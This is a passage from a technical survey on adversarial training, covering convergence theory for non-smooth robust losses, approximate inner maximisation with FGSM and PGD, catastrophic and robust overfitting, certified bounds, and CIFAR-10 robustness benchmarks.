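| Weakly convex with kinks | 1/a⁴ | 1/a⁴ |
| Weakly convex with a computable smooth approximation | 1/a³ | 1/a⁴ |
| Convex with kinks, ignoring logarithms | 1/a² | 1/a² |

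Kinks therefore slow down methods that use the full training set, but they don't change the order for methods that use random examples, including the usual ones for training neural networks. With minibatches of m examples, Deng and Gao bound the number of steps by the larger of 1/a³ and 1/(ma⁴), so with smoothing, larger minibatches can reduce the number of steps.

Smoothing is hard to apply to image classifiers because the perturbation set is a ball in thousands of dimensions. The ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners. Smoothing over a short list of perturbations only approximates the maximum over that list, which may be well below the true robust loss.

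### Faster convergence near sharp minima

Kinks can also help, because they allow a function to be sharp. A function is sharp if it rises at least in proportion to the distance from its nearest minimiser, so that F(θ) − min F ≥ s × distance for some s > 0. Smooth functions cannot be sharp near a minimum in the interior of their domain, because they flatten out there.

If F is also weakly convex, no other stationary point is close to a minimiser. Suppose θ is stationary and its nearest minimiser is at distance D > 0. Weak convexity with a zero subgradient gives F(θ) − min F ≤ (ρ/2)D², while sharpness gives F(θ) − min F ≥ sD. Therefore D ≥ 2s/ρ. In the example |θ² − 1|, s = 1 and ρ = 2, so every other stationary point must be at least 1 away from the minimisers, and the local maximum at 0 is exactly 1 away.

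Rahimi and Ahookhosh (2026), in *Relative Weak Convexity and Projected Subgradient Methods*, prove that a subgradient method started in such a neighbourhood reaches a global minimiser under several step-size rules. If the steps shrink geometrically, so does a bound on the distance to the minimisers. This is far faster than 1/a⁴, but it requires a good starting point and a sharp minimum. A robust loss can have a sharp minimum at a kink, as in this example, but kinks elsewhere don't make a minimum sharp.

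### A penalty that restores smoothness

The robust loss is smooth if the inner objective is strongly concave in the perturbation. Sinha and colleagues achieve this by charging the adversary for the size of its perturbation. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the inner problem becomes

maximise over δ: h(θ, δ) = g(θ, δ) − γ‖δ‖²

Suppose the gradient of g with respect to the input is L_zz-Lipschitz in the input. Then g curves upwards by at most L_zz in any input direction, while the penalty curves downwards by 2γ. If

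γ > L_zz/2

then h is strongly concave with constant μ = 2γ − L_zz and has only one maximiser. The paper's own condition is γ > L_zz, because it makes a weaker assumption about the penalty that also allows ½‖δ‖².

To prove that the penalised robust loss is smooth, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the maximisers at θ₁ and θ₂. By strong concavity,

μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² ≤ [∇_δh(θ₂, δ₁) − ∇_δh(θ₂, δ₂)]·(δ₂ − δ₁)

Because δ₂ is the maximiser at θ₂, the term with ∇_δh(θ₂, δ₂) contributes at most zero. Because δ₁ is the maximiser at θ₁, ∇_δh(θ₁, δ₁)·(δ₂ − δ₁) is also at most zero, so subtracting it cannot lower the bound. This leaves

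μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² ≤ [∇_δh(θ₂, δ₁) − ∇_δh(θ₁, δ₁)]·(δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ L_z‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖

The last step uses L_z, which limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. The same constant limits how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order. Dividing by μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ shows that the maximiser moves at most L_z/μ times as far as the parameters. The penalised robust loss is therefore smooth with constant

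L_θ + L_z²/(2γ − L_zz)

This constant grows without limit as γ falls towards L_zz/2. The argument also works if the adversary is both penalised and confined to a ball.

On the penalised objective, stochastic gradient descent with exact inner solutions brings the squared gradient norm down to O(1/√k) on average after k steps. Reaching a gradient norm of a still takes about 1/a⁴ steps, but this is now the gradient of the training objective itself, not of its envelope. Gradient ascent also solves the inner problem quickly because that problem is strongly concave. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

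The penalty has the disadvantage of changing the objective. Without a ball constraint, the size of the perturbation is the length of the input gradient at the maximiser divided by 2γ, so a large γ permits only small perturbations. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, L_zz = ‖w‖²/4, so γ must exceed ‖w‖²/8. If w has length 10, γ must be above 12.5 and the adversary can move an input by less than 0.4. As the weights grow during training, a fixed γ may stop being large enough.

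If we restrict perturbations to a ball of radius ε and also penalise them, the penalised loss is at most γε² below the true robust loss. Since γ must exceed L_zz/2, we can't reduce this bound below L_zzε²/2. With L_zz = 10 and ε = 0.5, for example, the two losses could differ by 1.25. If the loss is linear in the input, however, L_zz = 0 and γ can be as small as we like. In the example |θ² − 1|, the penalised loss is the Huber function of θ² − 1, which approaches the robust loss as γ goes to zero.

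### Theorems that need a concave inner problem

Many papers on min-max optimisation mention adversarial training as an application but assume that the inner objective is concave in δ. This assumption excludes most neural networks, whose loss can have many peaks as a function of the input. It even excludes robust logistic regression, because the logistic loss of a linear model is convex in the input.

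In *On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization*, Tapia-Riera, Castera and Papadakis (2026) prove that methods alternating one step on the parameters with one ascent step on the perturbation reach accuracy a in O(1/a²) steps with full gradients. This is the best possible order for these problems. The proof requires strong concavity because, without it, a single ascent step may not keep the perturbation close to the maximiser as the parameters change. The theorem covers the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues when γ > L_zz/2, with or without a ball, but not the usual robust risk of a neural network.

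By contrast, the rate of Davis and Drusvyatskiy does not depend on the shape of the inner objective. It applies to the robust risk of a network with smooth activations if we have exact worst-case perturbations and suitable bounds on the gradients. However, finding those perturbations may be intractable, and Sinha and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for networks with ReLUs.

### Networks with ReLUs

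ReLUs can produce kinks that bend downwards, which stop the robust loss from being weakly convex. The Moreau envelope does not remove such kinks. For −|u|, the proximal point is u + λ if u is positive and u − λ if u is negative, and at u = 0 both λ and −λ are proximal points. The envelope is −|u| − λ/2, which has the same kink as −|u| for every λ.

We can still smooth the function by averaging it over nearby points instead. If we average −|u| over all points within distance r, the result near zero is −(u² + r²)/(2r), which is smooth. In d dimensions, averaging an L-Lipschitz function over a ball of radius r changes its value by at most rL and gives a gradient with Lipschitz constant of order √d L/r.

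The gradient of this average leads to a weaker form of stationarity, called Goldstein stationarity. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Shi and Luo, 2026) defines the Goldstein subdifferential of F at θ as the convex hull of all Clarke subgradients at points within distance r of θ. A point is Goldstein stationary with accuracy a if this set contains a vector of length at most a. For |x| with r = 0.01, the point x = 0.001 qualifies because the slopes 1 and −1 both occur within distance r and average to zero.

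In more than one dimension, a point can be Goldstein stationary without any stationary point within distance r. Consider the function

min(v, 2 − v − 2|u|)

at the origin with r = 0.8. The gradients (0, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1) all occur within this distance, and a weighted average of them is zero. But the only stationary point is (0, 1), at distance 1, and no subgradient within distance 0.8 of the origin is shorter than 0.7. Goldstein stationarity therefore guarantees less than near-stationarity does for a weakly convex function.

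The weaker goal seems necessary. According to Li and Pan, earlier work shows that if the weak convexity constant can be arbitrarily large, no method based on values and subgradients can get close to a nearly stationary point in a number of steps that does not depend on the dimension. Randomised methods, but not deterministic ones, can find Goldstein stationary points of Lipschitz functions in a number of steps that does not depend on the dimension.

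These results apply to the robust risk of a ReLU network on a region where that risk is Lipschitz, because they do not use the shape of the inner problem. But gradient-based methods need gradients of the robust risk itself. With ReLUs, the worst input can be exactly at a kink of the network, as in the earlier example with score |x − θ|, and the gradient computed there may be wrong even if the attack is exact. Derivative-free methods avoid this problem, but they need more function values as the number of parameters grows.

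Shi and Luo also treat the min-max problem directly, without assuming weak convexity or smoothness. They average the loss over small random changes to both the parameters and the perturbation, and estimate gradients from loss values. They describe their work as the first to use these techniques when the whole objective is non-smooth. However, their theorems hold only if the inner problem is concave in δ, so the results do not cover ReLU networks under the usual attacks.

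The rates are also too slow for large models. When the inner objective is concave but not strongly concave, the number of loss values needed to find a Goldstein stationary point of the robust loss grows like d_θ^(11/2) d_x / (r⁵a⁸), where d_θ is the number of parameters and d_x is the size of the input. For a model with a million parameters, d_θ^(11/2) alone is 10³³.

Rahimi and Ahookhosh also cite earlier work showing that subgradient methods converge for tame functions, a class that excludes infinite oscillation and includes the usual losses of ReLU networks. Maximising over a standard norm ball preserves tameness, so the robust loss is tame too. Specifically, if the steps shrink suitably and the parameters stay bounded, the limit points are stationary in Clarke's sense. The result requires true subgradients of the robust loss and gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound how long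 training takes.

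## What happens when the worst-case perturbation is only approximated?

The convergence rates for non-convex adversarial training assume that we can find a worst-case perturbation exactly. For a neural network we usually can't, so training uses the perturbation an attack finds in a few steps. The approximation error may be harmless, or it may leave the network with no robustness.

### The attacks and the training loop

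Let ∇ₓg(θ, δ) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the perturbed input x + δ. For ℓ∞ perturbations, FGSM takes a single step of full size in every coordinate:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓg(θ, 0))

PGD takes several smaller steps of size α and returns to the perturbation set after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = Π[δₖ + α sign(∇ₓg(θ, δₖ))]

The projection Π cuts off every coordinate of δ at −ε and ε. Adversarial training repeats four steps:

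1. Draw a minibatch of training examples.
2. Hold θ fixed and run the attack on each example to get a perturbation δ̂ᵢ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at each perturbed example, treating δ̂ᵢ as a constant.
4. Average these gradients, move θ against the average, and return to step 1.

Each update takes two gradient computations with FGSM and K + 1 with K-step PGD.

FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, because the input gradient is a positive number times −y w. It is also exact with the squared loss, unless the model fits an example perfectly. The input gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged, although the robust loss is ε²‖w‖₁². Robust regression often produces such fits, so training with the explicit formula for the robust loss is safer.

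For a nonlinear model, FGSM maximises a linear approximation of the loss. Suppose this approximation is wrong by at most Cε²/2 anywhere in the ball. It may then overestimate the loss at FGSM's perturbation and underestimate the loss at the worst-case perturbation, each by up to Cε²/2, so the loss FGSM reaches is at most Cε² below the maximum. One step is therefore accurate when the radius ε is small and the loss is nearly linear in the input.

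### Why exact maximisation is hard

A ReLU network is linear in its input as long as no unit switches on or off. We could find the exact maximum by solving a linear program for every combination of active units, but m units can have up to 2ᵐ combinations.

No known shortcut avoids this growth in general, because even a two-layer network can encode a hard puzzle. Given whole numbers a₁, …, a_d, consider the score

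|δ₁| + … + |δ_d| − |a₁δ₁ + … + a_dδ_d|

Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, so the network needs 2d + 2 units. If every δⱼ is between −1 and 1, the score is at most d. It reaches d only if every δⱼ is 1 or −1 and the weighted sum is zero, so that the δⱼ split the numbers into two groups with equal totals. For (3, 1, 2) the maximum is 3, because 3 = 1 + 2. For (3, 1, 1) no equal split exists, so the maximum is 2.67. An algorithm that always found the maximum could decide whether an equal split exists, which is NP-hard.

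Liang and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming can find the smallest successful perturbation exactly for some small networks. For larger networks, the evidence for PGD is empirical. Because its final losses cluster tightly, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not find much higher maxima, but they do not rule out isolated ones that are hard to reach.

### Two errors in training

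A suboptimal perturbation makes the measured robust loss too low. The gradient computed at that perturbation and used for the update can also fail to be a subgradient of the robust loss.

Liang and colleagues show both errors in a model with one weight θ and one training example, which has input 0 and target 0. The loss at input x′ is max(θx′, 0)², where x′ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2. At x′ = 0, the loss and its slope in θ are both zero. The slope in x′ is also zero, so a gradient-based attack can stop there. The computed update is then zero, although the robust loss is θ² and its only subgradient at θ = 1 is 2.

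FGSM starts at x′ = 0, so it never moves and training never changes θ. PGD with a uniform random start gives the correct gradient in about half of its runs, because it reaches x′ = 1 from a positive start but stays where the loss is flat from a negative start.

Smaller errors do less damage. Suppose the loss at δ̂ is within s of the maximum and the loss is weakly convex in θ with constant ρ. If v is the gradient at δ̂, then

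φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − s + v·(θ′ − θ) − (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

This is the usual inequality for weakly convex functions with an extra error of s. Carrying s through the proof of Davis and Drusvyatskiy's rate adds 4ρs to the bound on the average squared gradient of the Moreau envelope. More training steps cannot remove this term. With ρ = 1 and s = 0.01, the term is 0.04, so the bound cannot guarantee a gradient norm below 0.2. The argument needs no assumption about how the loss depends on the input, but we can't compute s without knowing the true maximum.

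### A criterion for the inner problem

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure that we can compute. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is the largest further increase that a linear approximation at the current perturbation δ would allow:

c(δ) = max { (δ′ − δ)·∇ₓg(θ, δ) : ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε } = ε‖∇ₓg(θ, δ)‖₁ − δ·∇ₓg(θ, δ)

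The formula follows from the dual norm. FOSC is never negative, and it is zero when every coordinate either has zero slope or is at the limit in the direction that increases the loss.

If the loss is concave in the input, the true maximum is at most the FOSC value c(δ) above the current loss. Without concavity, FOSC can be zero at a poor perturbation. In the example from Liang and colleagues, it is zero at x′ = 0, where the loss is 1 below the maximum.

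The same thing can happen with linear regression. For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the adversary can move the prediction anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3. If the target is 1.1, the worst squared loss is 0.16, at a prediction of 0.7. PGD moves to 1.3 if its random start puts the prediction above 1.1, which happens a quarter of the time. The loss there is only 0.04, but FOSC is still zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, uses an FOSC threshold of 0.1 in its preliminary checks. Such a check can detect an attack that stopped too early, but not one that converged to a local maximum that is not the global one.

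### Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The parameter gradient is Lipschitz in both θ and the input, with constants L_θ and L_z, and the input gradient is Lipschitz in θ with constant L_xθ.
- The loss is strongly concave in the input throughout each perturbation set, with constant μ.
- The minibatch gradient has variance at most σ².

Suppose the attack brings FOSC down to at most c for every example. Strong concavity then puts the perturbation within √(c/μ) of the true maximiser, so the parameter gradient is wrong by at most L_z√(c/μ). With a suitable constant step size and enough steps, the average squared gradient of the robust risk over T steps is at most

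4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_z²c/μ

where L = L_θ + L_zL_xθ/μ, and Δ is the initial robust risk minus its minimum. The first term shrinks with more training, but the second depends only on the accuracy of the attack. If L_z = μ = 1 and c = 0.01, the second term is 0.02, so the guarantee never brings the gradient's length below about 0.14.

The strong concavity assumption excludes most neural networks, as in other theorems that need a concave inner problem. It also makes the robust loss smooth, so the theorem does not show how to handle kinks. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues, but there the concavity comes from a penalty on the perturbation, and the usual robust risk has no such penalty.

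### Do accurate attacks help throughout training?

Wang and colleagues found that PGD reached lower FOSC values early in training than later. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks, and replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, which improved final robustness. Their full method, dynamic training, stops each attack once FOSC falls below a threshold that decreases from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100.

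FOSC may also be low early in training because the loss is still nearly flat in the input. FOSC is at most 2ε‖∇ₓg‖₁, so a small gradient makes it small for any perturbation. The theorem doesn't explain why weak early attacks help, because its bound only improves as c gets smaller.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an eight-layer network with ε = 8/255. The C&W attack uses a different loss function, which Wang and colleagues optimise with 30 steps of PGD.

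| Training | No attack | FGSM | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout | 66.31% | 48.65% | 44.39% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 48.06% | 42.40% | 37.26% |

The advantage of dynamic training shrinks from 4.2 points under FGSM to 0.9 under C&W. On a larger network, it gained 2.9 points over Mądry and colleagues' model under 20-step PGD but only 0.5 under C&W. Most of the apparent gain may therefore depend on which attack is used to measure it. A weak attack can also overstate robustness, as in the first row, where the same network appears to have 49% robust accuracy under FGSM but 36% under C&W.

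Accurate perturbations may also matter more for some examples than for others. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified training images that the network misclassified under an attack of radius only 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations of these images to that radius, or to zero, hardly changed the final robustness, but weakening the attacks on the remaining images reduced it substantially.

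### Guarantees for two-layer networks

Some theorems avoid the inner problem by assuming that the worst-case perturbation is given. Mianjy and Arora (2023) report in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that two earlier papers use this assumption to prove that training reaches a small robust training error. Gao and colleagues (2019) require smooth activations and a network whose width grows exponentially with the input dimension. Zhang and colleagues (2020) allow ReLUs and need only polynomial width. Both analyses apply to very wide networks with a particular initialisation.

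Mianjy and Arora instead count the PGD steps. They study two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which compute max(qu, u) for a slope q between 0 and 1, and train only the first layer. The adversary uses ℓ2 perturbations of radius ε. They assume that some linear classifier separates the data with a margin γ greater than ε.

Mianjy and Arora's attack maximises −log(1 + exp(margin)) instead of the logistic loss. Both functions decrease as the margin grows, so they have the same maximisers. When the network is confidently right, the logistic loss gives PGD very short steps, and the new function has a steeper slope there. The change makes no difference to PGD that uses only the sign of the gradient. Mianjy and Arora found that it had little effect on test performance.

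The theorem bounds a weaker kind of robust error on new data. It shows that on the order of 1/((γ − ε)²a²) training steps are enough to reduce this error to 2a. Each attack needs more steps as the weights grow, and the worst-case total is on the order of 1/((γ − ε)⁴a⁵) attack steps.

An attack counts in this weaker error only if it pushes the margin below −β when the first-layer weights are rescaled to total length 1. The theorem requires β ≥ 2ε(1 − q)κ√m, where m is the number of units and κ is the size of each second-layer weight. But a perturbation of length ε can change the score of such a network by at most εκ√m. So when q is below 1/2, as with the common choice of 0.01, no attack can push a correctly classified example below −β, and the theorem bounds only errors the network makes without an adversary. A corollary in the paper shrinks κ to allow a smaller β, but this shrinks the possible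 change in the score by the same factor. The guarantee is strongest at q = 1, where β can be zero, but the network is then linear.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can appear to succeed while robustness to stronger attacks falls to nearly zero, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measures it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a package that combines several strong attacks. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under AutoAttack at the training radius.

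| Single-step training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.81% / 74.72% | 80.23% / 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM (random start) | 90.64% / 71.47% | 61.65% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM (added noise) | 89.27% / 73.14% | 62.56% / 30.17% |
| ℓp-FGSM (different norm, no noise) | 89.02% / 76.14% | 71.12% / 32.13% |

The different results at the two radii are consistent with the error bound Cε² for FGSM. At a small radius, one step comes close to the maximum loss. At a larger radius, training can make the loss surface more curved, which increases C and lowers the loss at the FGSM perturbation without lowering the true maximum.

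Suppose the loss at distance s along the FGSM direction is 4s(ε − s)/ε². The loss increases at first, so FGSM takes its full step to s = ε, where the loss is zero. There is then no loss to reduce when training on this perturbation, even though the loss reaches its maximum of 1 at s = ε/2. PGD with smaller steps would find that maximum.

Single-step training sometimes works. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a network trained this way in *Fast is better than free* with 43.21% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' larger network, trained with multi-step PGD, has 44.04%.

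Multi-step attacks remain more reliable for training at large radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. At ε = 32/255, robust accuracy was zero for N-FGSM, 3.46% for N-FGSM with the AAER regulariser, and 4.13% for 10-step PGD. At ε = 8/255, all three were between 22.68% and 23.78%.

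### Minimising an upper bound

An attack gives a lower bound on the robust loss. We can instead minimise an upper bound, so that a low training loss guarantees a low robust loss on the training examples.

Interval arithmetic is a simple way to do this. It starts with the range [xⱼ − ε, xⱼ + ε] for each input value and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. A linear layer maps the centres c and half-widths r of the ranges to Wc + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU applies max(u, 0) to both ends of its range. The ranges of the final scores give a bound on the loss, and the calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

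For a linear classifier, interval arithmetic gives the exact lower end of the margin's range, y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. For deeper networks the bound can be loose, because it treats the units as independent. For example, two ReLUs can compute the score |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). If x is between −0.5 and 0.5, each unit can reach 0.5, so interval arithmetic allows a score of 1. The two units are never active at once, so the true maximum is 0.5. For an example labelled −1, the bound on the logistic loss is 1.31, while the robust loss is 0.97.

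Minimising a loose bound forces the network to become simple enough for the bound to be useful, which can reduce its accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer network trained for verification that classifies 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the bound is nearly tight. The single-step network from *Fast is better than free* reaches 83.34% without an attack and 43.21% under AutoAttack, but has no comparable proof. The networks also differ in size, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

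The upper bound still has kinks. The absolute values in |W| create them where a weight is zero, as in the ℓ∞-robust linear model, and the ReLUs add more.

### Convex training of two-layer networks

A two-layer ReLU network becomes linear in its weights once we fix which units are active on which training examples. Pilanci and Ergen used this in 2020 to write ordinary training as a convex problem, and Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi extended the approach to adversarial training in 2022.

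The method lists the possible activation patterns. Pattern p has an indicator sᵢₚ, which is 1 if a unit with that pattern is active on example i and 0 otherwise. It also has two weight vectors, vₚ and uₚ, for units that raise and lower the score. The score on example i is then

Σₚ sᵢₚ (vₚ − uₚ)·xᵢ

For robust training, the pattern has to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. The dual norm turns this requirement into a convex constraint:

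(2sᵢₚ − 1) vₚ·xᵢ ≥ ε‖vₚ‖∗

with the same constraint on uₚ. No unit can then switch on or off within the ball around a training example, so the score is linear there. The worst margin is

yᵢ Σₚ sᵢₚ (vₚ − uₚ)·xᵢ − ε‖Σₚ sᵢₚ (vₚ − uₚ)‖∗

A convex decreasing loss of this margin is convex in the weights, so a solver can find the global minimum without running an attack.

One cost is that the constraints exclude networks whose units switch inside a ball, even if those networks are more robust. The minimum is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest robust risk that a sufficiently wide two-layer network could achieve with the same regularisation. The other cost is the number of patterns. For n examples in general position with d features, it is

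2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), summed over k = 0, …, d − 1

where C(n − 1, k) is a binomial coefficient. Ten examples with two features have only 20 patterns, but 1,000 examples with ten features have about 5 × 10²¹. In practice one can sample a small set of patterns, which keeps the problem convex but loses the guarantee of finding the best network among all patterns.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 was 73.71%. That model was trained using 300 million synthetic images and had 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unperturbed images, but its model was not on the April list.

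These results do not come from solving the inner problem much more accurately. Wu and colleagues still use a 10-step attack. Their training method, TRADES, also has a slightly different objective, the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the predictions within the ball. In one comparison, a smaller model's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% when it was trained only on original images and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were synthetic.

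Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. Under AutoAttack, a model called MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would have put it first on RobustBench, but an attack adapted to the model's unusual components reduced this to 73.10%. For another model, which contains a differential equation solver, a stronger evaluation reduced robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. Liang and colleagues also found that AutoAttack's default iteration limits often stop its attacks before they reach their best loss.

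Robust models still make more mistakes on unperturbed images than the best ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 99.44% as its reference accuracy for ordinary CIFAR-10 models, and finds that adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on unperturbed images even when the networks compared have the same architecture.

### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a small gradient step does not turn one text into another. One way to apply the robust objective is to put the perturbation set around the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, and run PGD there. Most points in that set do not correspond to any text, and a reworded prompt can be far outside it. A low robust loss on embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to rewording, even if PGD finds the exact maximum.

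## Does non-smoothness hurt performance on new data, and does smoothing help?

The convergence guarantees above concern the robust risk on the training examples, but a model also has to withstand attacks on new inputs. In ordinary training, a large network can usually fit its training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this pattern, called robust overfitting, in 2020.

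### Robust overfitting

Xiao and colleagues reproduced the pattern in their 2022 paper on stability. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100. They got the same result when they trained an already trained robust ImageNet network for 50 more epochs. When they kept the learning rate at 0.01 and varied the radius from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii.

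In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) measured the gap between robust training and test accuracy at radii from 0 to 8/255. The gap was already large at 2/255 and grew with the radius. On CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs, started falling when the learning rate was first cut, rose slightly at the second cut and then levelled off. The gap grew throughout training.

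### Uniform stability

One explanation for poor performance on new data is that the robust loss has kinks. This explanation relies on uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result depends on any single training example. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every pair of datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every test example z, the models trained on S and S′ have expected robust losses on z that differ by at most s. The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

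The expected gap between test risk and training risk is then also at most s. We can show this by replacing training example zᵢ with a fresh example zᵢ′ from the same distribution and retraining. The two examples are interchangeable, so the original model's expected loss on zᵢ equals the retrained model's expected loss on zᵢ′. The test risk is the original model's expected loss on zᵢ′. The two models' training sets differ in one example, so their expected losses on zᵢ′ differ by at most s. Averaging the expected loss on zᵢ over i gives the expected training risk, so the same bound holds for the gap.

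If the robust loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, the losses of the two trained models on any example differ by at most L times the distance between their parameter vectors, so it is enough to bound that distance.

### How far two training runs drift apart

Both runs start at the same parameters and draw examples in the same random order. Let dₜ be the distance between their parameters after t steps of size α. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.

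In all the other steps, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, these steps never move the two runs' parameters further apart. If the loss has a kink between the parameters, a step can move them further apart. For example, on |u| with step size α = 0.2, parameters of 0.01 and −0.01 move to −0.19 and 0.19, so the distance between them rises from 0.02 to 0.38.

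For the robust loss, two gradients on the same example differ by at most L_θdₜ + η, where η = 2L_zε is the limit on the jump derived earlier. Suppose the robust loss is convex and α ≤ 1/L_θ. Xiao and colleagues prove that a shared step then increases the distance by at most αη. Combining the two kinds of step gives the recursion

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ E[dₜ] + α(η + 2L/n)

After T steps the expected distance is at most αT(η + 2L/n). Multiplying by L bounds the gap:

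gap ≤ 2L²αT/n + 2LL_zεαT

The first term is the bound that Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 for smooth convex losses, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The second term comes from the adversary, and more data does not reduce it.

A different argument covers convex losses with kinks of any size. If g and g′ are the two subgradients in a shared step, the squared distance changes by

−2α(g − g′)·(θ − θ′) + α²‖g − g′‖²

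Convexity makes the inner product nonnegative, and ‖g − g′‖ is at most 2L, so the squared distance grows by at most 4α²L² in each step. Over T steps, the distance grows by at most 2αL√T. Bassily and colleagues established this order, α√T, in 2020. It does not depend on the radius ε, so it cannot explain the radius's effect.

### A tighter bound for convex losses

We can combine the two arguments. Let q = ‖g − g′‖. A lemma in the 2022 stability paper shows that when q exceeds η, the inner product is at least (q − η)²/L_θ. With α ≤ 1/L_θ, the squared distance then grows by at most

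α²[q² − 2(q − η)²]

This is largest at q = 2η, where it equals 2α²η². If q is at most η, the growth is at most α²η². The shared steps therefore contribute at most √2 αη√T to the distance, instead of αηT.

The table compares the bounds for L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255, α = 0.01, n = 50,000 and T = 100,000.

| Assumption and argument | Bound on the gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex loss | 2L²αT/n | 0.04 |
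| Any convex Lipschitz loss | 2L²α√T + 2L²αT/n | 6.4 |
| Convex robust loss, adding distances | 2LL_zεαT + 2L²αT/n | 63 |
| Convex robust loss, adding squared distances | 2√2 LL_zεα√T + 2L²αT/n | 0.32 |

The bound with εαT is the weakest here, even though it uses more information than the second one, because it assumes that every kink pushes the runs apart in the same direction. But in the |u| example, the next step brings the parameters back to 0.01 and −0.01.

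The √T order is the best possible for the distance between parameters. Xiao and colleagues adapt an example from Bassily and colleagues in which the ordinary training examples all have the loss

η max(0, θ₁ − v, …, θ_T − v)

Training on these ordinary examples alone never moves θ from 0. One unusual example pushes every coordinate slightly above the threshold v. Each later step on an ordinary example lowers a different coordinate by about αη. These moves are perpendicular, so their combined length is about αη√T.

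For non-convex losses, a shared step can also multiply the existing distance by 1 + αL_θ, and the argument with squared distances no longer works. With step sizes that shrink like 1/t, the 2022 paper gives a bound of order T^q(ε + 1/n), where q depends on the step size.

### Do kinks explain robust overfitting?

These bounds limit how large the gap can get, but they don't show that a gap will appear. The lower bound doesn't show this either, because it concerns the distance between parameters in an artificial problem, and two models can have very different parameters but similar test losses. This artificial problem also needs at least as many parameters as training steps.

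For a fixed network, the adversary's term cannot describe the gap between training and test risk when n is very large. If the parameters and inputs stay in a bounded region and the robust loss is Lipschitz in θ, this gap shrinks to zero everywhere in the region as n grows, whatever the training algorithm, while the terms with εαT and εα√T stay the same. Modern networks have so many parameters that this argument may need far more data than is available, so kinks could still matter at realistic sample sizes.

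The theory fits the timing of robust overfitting less well. When the step size varies, the bound with εαT grows with the sum of the step sizes. The first 100 epochs of the 200-epoch schedule contribute about 95% of that sum, so the bound should grow much more slowly after the first drop in the learning rate, but this is when robust test accuracy starts to fall. Xiao and colleagues find that the theory fits better when the learning rate is fixed. The decline then looks roughly linear in T at small radii and closer to √T at large ones.

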